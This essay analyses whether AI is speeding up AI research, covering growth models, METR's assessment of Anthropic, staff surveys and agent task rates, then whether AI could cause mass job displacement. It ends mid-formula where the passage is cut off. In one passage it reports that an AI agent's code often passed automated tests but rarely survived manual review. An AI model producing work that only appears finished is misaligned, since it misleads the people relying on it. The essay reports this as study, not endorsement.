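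"AI that improves AI" can mean anything from adjusting a few settings to replacing everyone who works on AI. At the modest end is automated tuning, in which a program varies settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes in response to each batch of data. People choose which settings the program may vary and which score it should raise, and a computer can calculate that score. If a tuned model then tunes its successor, the process has some feedback, but there is little left to gain once the program has found the best settings.

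A research community also decides which problems deserve attention, invents new tests when the old ones become too easy, notices when a score has gone up for the wrong reason, and divides scarce chips among rival projects. These decisions can't be checked against known answers. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards answers a computer can verify. Models trained this way may well become excellent at tuning long before they are good at choosing a research direction.

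Several definitions in Cunningham's survey are attempts to say what replacing the community would involve. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson require AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. Davidson and Tom Houlden ask for much more, namely 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each just as capable and thinking 30 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra's milestones are about what would happen if someone were removed:

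- At adequacy, AI can just barely keep a sector going without any people.
- At parity, removing the AI would slow the sector down more than removing all the people.
- At supremacy, removing the people would make the sector more productive.

Cotra's milestones have the advantage of covering the work between tasks. An AI might complete every item on a list of research tasks and still not reach adequacy, because it couldn't decide what to work on next without humans.

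### A growth model

How long feedback lasts depends on the balance between two effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, and each advance leaves harder problems behind. A simple model contains both. Let *A* be the level of AI software, *L* the amount of research labour and *K* the computing power available for experiments:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*) × *A*^(−*b*)

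The growth rate here is proportional, such as 10% a year. The exponent *a* measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses 0.55, from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At that value, doubling the labour makes progress about 46% faster. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* makes further progress about 24% slower, other things equal.

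When people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as a company can hire. Progress can stay steady for years if hiring and new chips just make up for the harder problems. Now suppose that AI does the research. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research. If *K* stays fixed, the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

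If *a* is larger than *b*, growth speeds up as *A* rises. If *a* is smaller, growth fades.

If *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.4, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.15, so each doubling of *A* takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 10.8 months and the tenth less than 5. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take about six and a half years. After ten years and a few weeks, *A* becomes infinite and the model breaks down.

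With *b* = 0.7, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−0.15), and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the one before. The second takes 13.3 months, the tenth about two and a half years, and all ten together nearly 17 years. AI is still improving AI at every step and progress never stops, but it keeps slowing unless someone adds more chips.

After three doublings, these two cases differ by less than nine months. That gap would be hard to distinguish from noise, because the field's pace also depends on budgets and chip deliveries. An early speed-up is therefore weak evidence about whether the process will sustain itself.

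The assumption that labour rises one for one with software quality is also doubtful. If each 1% improvement in software adds *m*% to research labour, the condition for acceleration becomes *a* × *m* > *b*. With *a* = 0.55, each doubling of *A* has to multiply research labour by at least 1.7 if *b* = 0.4, and by at least 2.4 if *b* = 0.7. Labour could grow that much because a better model may have better ideas as well as work faster. Whitfill and Cunningham regard the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their more detailed framework.

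Passing the threshold may not mean much in practice either. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model of the wider economy in which an explosion can take many decades to show if feedback only just exceeds the threshold. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, the time each trip around the loop takes. Growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The simple equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, when in reality someone has to train the next model first. Growth could still be faster than exponential without heading towards infinity at a fixed date, a possibility Forethought considers neglected.

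### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

METR's finding concerns overall progress. The day after METR's report came out, Cotra (2026) used the finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate the labour uplift, meaning how many times faster researchers would have to work to make the same progress without AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

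The calculation treats capability as the product of training compute and the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress doubles to four units while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to account for two thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra arrives at a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

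Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which corresponds to *a* = 0.5 in the growth model. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra computing power for experiments.

That is only enough to start the faster pace. Researchers who move twice as fast use up the easy ideas twice as fast, and a company can't hire people any faster to compensate, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Suppose the acceleration has left algorithms twice as good as they would otherwise have been, and that *b* is 0.4. Holding the pace then takes 2^(0.4/0.5), or about 1.7, times as much labour, which raises the range of 4 to 9 to roughly 7 to 16. Cotra's estimate for today is about 10, with considerable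 uncertainty in both directions.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, so that they read, argue and write ten times as fast too. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute a speed-up of 1.7 to AI. Applying Cotra's method to these figures, and assuming that algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, gives a wide range:

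| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

Thomas Kwa guessed in a July note for METR (2026) that an uplift of about 3.5 for researchers would double overall research output. His figure is below Cotra's range, but the two may not disagree by much. The growth model with *a* = 0.55 gives almost exactly the same figure if only algorithmic progress doubles in speed and training compute is left out of the calculation.

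Tadepalli makes a more serious objection. If AI made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, since untested ideas are worth little. If labour and computing power grew by the same factor, each would need to grow only 2 to 3 times to make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, whereas labour alone would need to grow 4 to 9 times. Tadepalli argues that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The argument relies on what a sensible company would do, and figures on Anthropic's experimental computing power would be better evidence.

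### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra writes in the subtitle that if acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". On this reasoning, more capable models will speed up researchers further, who will then produce still more capable models sooner. The extrapolation depends mostly on three assumptions. AI has to be the main cause of the present speed-up. The boost AI gives to researchers' labour has to keep growing faster than new ideas get harder to find. And neither computing power for experiments nor the human part of research can become a hard limit.

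Runaway growth within one year needs feedback well above the threshold. In the growth model with *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.4, the time *A* takes to reach infinity is about ten times the length of its first doubling, so this would happen within a year only if the first doubling took no more than about five weeks. If each doubling of *A* multiplied research labour by four instead of two, a first doubling of four to five months would be enough. Someone could therefore accept that AI research is accelerating itself and still reasonably expect the process to take a decade.

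The AI Futures Project, where several co-writers of AI 2027 work, reached similarly early dates using other methods. Lifland and colleagues forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough that a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Extending Anthropic's automation chart gives late 2027, and extending the staff's own reports of labour uplift gives mid-2028. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

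Their simplest estimate assumes no further acceleration. Research taste, roughly the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, keeps improving at its recent rate, and the estimate still puts a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027. So very capable AI researchers could arrive soon even if the feedback is too weak for an explosion. Whether progress then accelerated would depend on whether they made the next advance faster than the problems got harder.

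These forecasts come from people whose previous model had just failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The group naturally revised its forecasts towards faster progress, but a model that misses by this much may be wrong about what happens next too, perhaps in the other direction.

### Why the loop might be too weak

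The growth model above makes the optimistic assumption that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, the weak-link formula from Jones and Tonetti applies to AI research too. With labour at 55% of the research input and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite labour would make progress on algorithms only about 2.2 times as fast. Progress would then slow again as problems got harder, even if *b* were tiny.

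Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two versions of the model gave divergent answers, so the historical data don't settle what the elasticity is. If algorithms at Anthropic really are improving 2 to 3 times as fast in 2026, they are already at or near the ceiling of 2.2. This hints that either the elasticity is higher than 0.5 or extra computing power accounts for part of the speedup, as Tadepalli suspects.

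In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This would be strong evidence against this objection if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Naam (2026), a technologist and novelist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that diminishing returns leave the self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, let alone run away. Keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, he argues, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

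Naam's September essay argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's November report has weakened that argument considerably. Naam's estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, since a speed-up can happen and then fade, but it is hard to reconcile with Cotra's figures. In the growth model, with *a* = 0.55 and *b* = 0.7, if the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, each doubling of software quality adds only about 9 to 19% to research labour. Software would then have had to become more than 8,000 times as good for labour uplift to rise from about 1 to about 10. If Cotra is even roughly right about the uplift, Naam's estimate is probably too low, unless most of the uplift came from something other than better models, such as running many more copies of them.

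Narayanan doubts that RSI would lead to superintelligence because he thinks the bottlenecks are external. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the loop itself is less affected by the slow experiments on patients and firms that hold back AI methods in general. Those experiments are more of a problem for the AI that the loop produces, which might be a brilliant AI researcher but know little more about medicine than its predecessors did.

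Whitfill and Cunningham list narrow gains of this kind, along with shortages of data, experiments and computing power, as reasons the acceleration might not last. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They suggest values for the main parameters but describe them as very loose and a first draft.

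They and Naam both want AI companies to release more data. One especially useful figure would be how much labour uplift rises from one model to the next while computing power for experiments stays the same. A company could measure this each time it gave its researchers a new model, and a few such measurements would be better evidence about *m* than any extrapolation from a single doubling.

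## How much AI speeds up AI research, and how this is measured

Without that experiment, the evidence comes from rougher measures. The weakest are counts of lines of code, which are only loosely related to research. The strongest are indices of how good a company's models are. These come close to measuring research acceleration itself, but they don't show what caused it.

### Lines of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

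The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic cannot trace the origin of every line. But it would be just as high if AI had replaced typing and changed nothing else. The eightfold increase is more relevant, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. Since nobody would have spent that time, the fixes did not bring the next model four years closer.

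Thomas Kwa's July note for METR tries to estimate research productivity from code output. Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good as one written before 2025, and no wordier. Under that assumption, every economic model in the note implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about quality and length. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done. As for quality, many of Anthropic's own staff thought in late 2025 that Claude's code was still worse than human code.

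### Asking researchers how much faster they are

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Limiting the question to those projects excludes the extra work that inflates counts of code, so it comes fairly close to measuring labour uplift. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

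By October the staff's own figure had reached about 12. This average came from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated it as very loose evidence.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes a fourfold uplift to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered an uplift that large very unlikely. A respondent who answered "four" may have been thinking mostly of the parts of the job where AI helps.

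Experimental evidence suggests that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised controlled trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own software projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed that AI was making them faster. METR also gave a small set of the same tasks to an AI agent. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so developers may have lost time repairing code that looked finished.

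The trial tested tools from early 2025 in one setting, and METR warns against generalizing beyond that. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) describes newer data on how AI accelerates software developers, so the slowdown probably no longer holds, although improvements in the tools do not make people better at judging how much they help.

In a May 2026 survey (METR 2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI tools had made them about 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. The same people thought in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although tools from around that time slowed developers down in the trial. The respondents may have been doing different work from those developers, but METR sees tentative reasons to doubt that the gains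 were as large as reported.

METR (2026) had similar complaints about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Changes in self-reports may be more informative than their level, because a bias in March was probably still there in October. But a poll of 130 people and a round of emoji votes are too different for the rise from 4 to 12 to count as a measured tripling.

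### Which tasks agents can finish

Checking whether an agent finished a task is easier than checking whether it made someone faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks given to them by staff. In October, the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

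The agents' success rate varied a great deal between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Agents can presumably recognize signs of trouble in a training run. Inference code has to be correct, run very fast and fit into a large existing system.

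A success rate is not a speed-up, and the relationship between them isn't proportional. Suppose that a task takes three hours by hand, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is worthless. The average task then takes half an hour plus three hours times the failure rate:

| Agent's success rate | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
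| 25% (inference code, October) | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs, October) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

Under these hypothetical but fairly reasonable assumptions, agents were barely worth using in March and clearly worth using by October. A further rise of the same size would increase the pace of research much more. The example also leaves out the price of the agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

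OpenAI's figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Researchers may have learned over the summer which tasks suit an agent, which would have raised the success rate even without a better model. They may also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement.

Anthropic's automation levels avoid part of this problem because they cover a sample of the company's research tasks, not just the ones staff delegated. Anthropic proposed them in September along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

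The levels measure who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. Level 5, for work without human involvement, stood at 0% in August, but that doesn't rule out a large speedup. If a researcher spends ten minutes supervising what used to be a day's work, the task stays below level 5 even though the researcher's time on it has fallen by a factor of nearly fifty. Conversely, Claude could lead a task from start to finish while the project is held up for a week waiting for chips.

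Giving every model the same task allows a fair comparison between them, because the mix of work doesn't change. With each release, Anthropic asks Claude to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

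Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview handled software tasks that take a person "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks to test it on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

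### How a capability index works

Measures based on code, opinions and finished tasks track the work that goes into research, not how fast the models improve. Measuring the rate of improvement requires placing a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 on the same scale. No single benchmark can do this, because the old model scores close to zero on a hard benchmark and the new model scores close to 100% on an easy one, so neither shows how far apart they are.

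The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this by combining many benchmarks, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. An index of this kind borrows its mathematics from exam design. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as models get better:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

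A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates *C*, *D* and *a*, which nobody observes directly, by searching for the values that best reproduce all the models' scores.

If an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 3, both with a steepness of 1, a model with capability 1 should score 73% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with capability 3 should score 95% and 50%, and one with capability 5 should score 99% and 88%. Between the second model and the third, the score rises by only 4 points on the easy benchmark but by 38 on the hard one. As long as benchmarks overlap in this way, the index can link models that have no useful test in common.

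The scale's units are arbitrary, so analysts compare growth rates. If the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration is 1.9, and rescaling the units would not change that ratio.

This ratio has two weaknesses. First, it depends heavily on the earlier period. If the true earlier rate was 12 points instead of 10, the same recent progress gives an acceleration of only 1.6. Second, and harder to fix, the steps from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5 on the scale count equally only because of an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. A different assumption can stretch the top of the scale relative to the bottom, which makes recent progress look faster because the recent models are all at the top.

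### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, relies on such an index for its main public evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

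One estimate is that AECI scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's illustration that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly a tripling of the pace of progress. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

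When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact of the baseline. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. The lower estimate would imply a much smaller effect on researchers. By Cotra's method, an overall speed-up of 1.4 due entirely to AI would have required an initial labour uplift of only about 3, compared with 6 to 9 for a doubling.

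Unreleased models are the main reason to think the change is more than a single jump. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit one step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, whereas the public version put the effect of AI at less than a factor of 2. That gap is awkward for Anthropic because its policy attaches consequences to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

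Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They based this on more than the index, but METR discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

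So outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. METR had little reason to exaggerate, and its team had not expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But Anthropic could decline requests for data, and it dropped a planned check of how it splits computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests that the central estimate is wrong, but on the public evidence alone, an acceleration of about 1.5 would be nearly as easy to defend as one of 2.

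### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This figure is a subjective judgement, much less firm than the 1.9, and according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

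Anthropic's staff disagreed. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more of them with AI.

Tadepalli objects that much of the credit should go to the extra chips needed to run more experiments. Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause, there could still be an effect from research compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas before a model's main training run.

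Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour. With labour's exponent at 0.55, as in the earlier growth model, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together the two doublings make progress twice as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. Tadepalli does not explain the remaining 20%.

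The result assumes that extra computing power costs the same however much of it researchers use. In practice the company has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, reports Tadepalli's own test of this assumption. If each additional unit costs more than the last, the company adds less computing power and AI's share of the credit rises. That share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost goes up about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing power.

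The objection requires research compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, and spending figures do not establish that. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company could clearly afford more experiments, but its spending also grew quickly in the earlier period, when progress was slower, and steady growth in an input would not by itself make progress accelerate. The totals also presumably include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how fast research compute grew.

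How much of the speedup is "due to AI" also depends on what that phrase means. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, then without AI it would not have had that reason to add chips. An estimate of how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI should therefore credit AI with much of the compute effect too, and 80% may not be far off. Tadepalli's split is the right one for predicting what would happen if a regulator capped research compute, which is the use Tadepalli intends. The split also matters for whether acceleration can sustain itself, because a loop that needs more chips at every turn depends on chip factories and power stations, which AI research does not speed up directly.

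### Work that is hard to grade

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report that METR gives this as one reason it could be overstating the acceleration, since progress on "messy" tasks may have been slower. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has the same doubt about complex real-world work but still considers the central finding significant. Research includes many messy tasks, such as deciding which question to ask and whether to believe a surprising result.

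Some of Anthropic's tests get closer to this kind of work. In one, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the task was still well specified. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

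Another test measured judgement directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, acted as judge. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But on 127 other moments, where the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the AI's suggestion about 20% of the time.

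Anthropic replies that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. The company estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If it takes 5% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research labour becomes at most 20 times as productive. If it takes 20%, the limit is 5 times. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is therefore possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up used to take less than a tenth of researchers' time.

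That share may be larger than it appears on timesheets, because choosing among experiments matters more when they are easy to run. Anthropic's staff already produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

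## What would count as mass displacement of workers

Mass displacement of workers is the other proposed criterion for deciding that AI has stopped being a normal technology. It is separate from self-improving research because AI could transform the work of a few thousand researchers while leaving everyone else's job much as it was. This criterion is difficult to use because normal technologies also destroy jobs.

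Farming is the clearest example. Agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 21.5% in 1930, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*, 2005). Farmers replaced most of their horses and mules with tractors, and after the Second World War they also bought cheap fertilisers, pesticides and mechanical harvesters. Lasting mass unemployment did not follow this decline in farming's share of employment.

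The change was painful in the 1930s, when farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression and there were few other jobs in the countryside. Someone who judged the tractor by the labour market of 1933 might well have called it a catastrophe. Later, other work became easier to find. Farm households had once earned less than the national average, but by 2002 they earned nearly $8,000 more, and 93% of them had income from outside the farm. These figures leave out the families who gave up farming, but they suggest that decent jobs were available.

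Mass displacement occurs only if machines take over so much work that a large share of the people who want jobs cannot find comparable ones for years. Here, a comparable job is one that pays about as much after inflation for similar hours, even if the work is completely different. The number of jobs that disappear is therefore a poor criterion.

### Where new jobs come from

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. New tasks in which people have the advantage restore demand for labour, which they call the reinstatement effect. Workers' share of income depends on the balance between these two effects.

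Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, people do 60 of them, and buyers spend the same amount on each. Labour then receives 60% of income. The table shows two rounds in which some tasks are automated and new ones are invented. People do the new tasks in the first round, and machines do them in the second.

| Stage | All tasks | Tasks people do | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 60% |
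| Machines take over 20 tasks | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| People do 50 new tasks | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| Machines take over 30 tasks | 150 | 60 | 40% |
| Machines do 75 new tasks | 225 | 60 | 27% |

If people had done the last 75 tasks, labour's share would have returned to 60%. Because machines do them, the same inventions reduce labour's share further. Average pay could still avoid falling, but only if total income grew to 2.25 times its level at the end of the first round.

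In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour because the model assumes that people are better at them than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question whether new tasks are really new. Prompt engineering, which looked like a new occupation, consists of deciding what output you want, writing something down, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did long before chatbots existed. An AI that could already do every step of this kind could do a new job as soon as the job existed.

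A weaker reinstatement effect would not by itself show that a technology is abnormal. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effect had already weakened in the United States over the three decades before their paper, while displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing. Both changes slowed employment growth, as did slower productivity growth.

### The lump of labour and comparative advantage

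Many people who dismiss the fear of mass unemployment say it rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so a job lost to a machine is gone for good. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses "AI job-doomers" of this error. So does David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in an essay that Fortune (2026) describes. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* explains the usual mechanism, in which technology makes some goods cheaper and consumers spend the savings on other things, which helps create new jobs. The column adds that governments and central banks may react too slowly to short-term disruption.

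The amount of work is not fixed, but people won't necessarily do the extra work, because consumers might spend their savings on things that machines also make. ITIF separately argues that people would still have plenty to do because AI can't look after toddlers, arrest criminals or lay stone. This may be true for a long time, but it is a forecast about AI and robots, and the fact that the amount of work isn't fixed doesn't support it.

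The argument from comparative advantage is stronger because it allows for AI that is better than people at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2026) supposes that a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical appointments or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of appointments in the same time. Using the AI for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the AI does the engineering and the doctor keeps seeing patients, despite being a fifth as productive at it.

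But the doctor's pay depends on how scarce computing power is. Suppose companies build so many chips that the same amount of computing power earns only $500 in any use, including medicine. AI then supplies appointments until their price halves, so the doctor's work sells for $100. The doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but would earn half as much.

Smith replies to this kind of objection that abundant AI would make society so rich that demand for AI's best uses would keep rising, and so would the cost of diverting it to lesser uses. But Smith also accepts that people are safe only if something limits AI without limiting them. A shortage of chips would do that, but a shortage of energy would not, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them once city land and their keepers' time had more profitable uses.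 Smith thinks governments would step in before AI priced people out of food and fuel, and favours some limit on the resources data centres can use.

Comparative advantage implies that some human work will be worth doing, but as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, it implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. Barnett (2025) observes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a job can always be "created" for someone willing to work for almost nothing.

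Barnett's case for low wages starts from diminishing returns. In a standard model of production,

output = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.4

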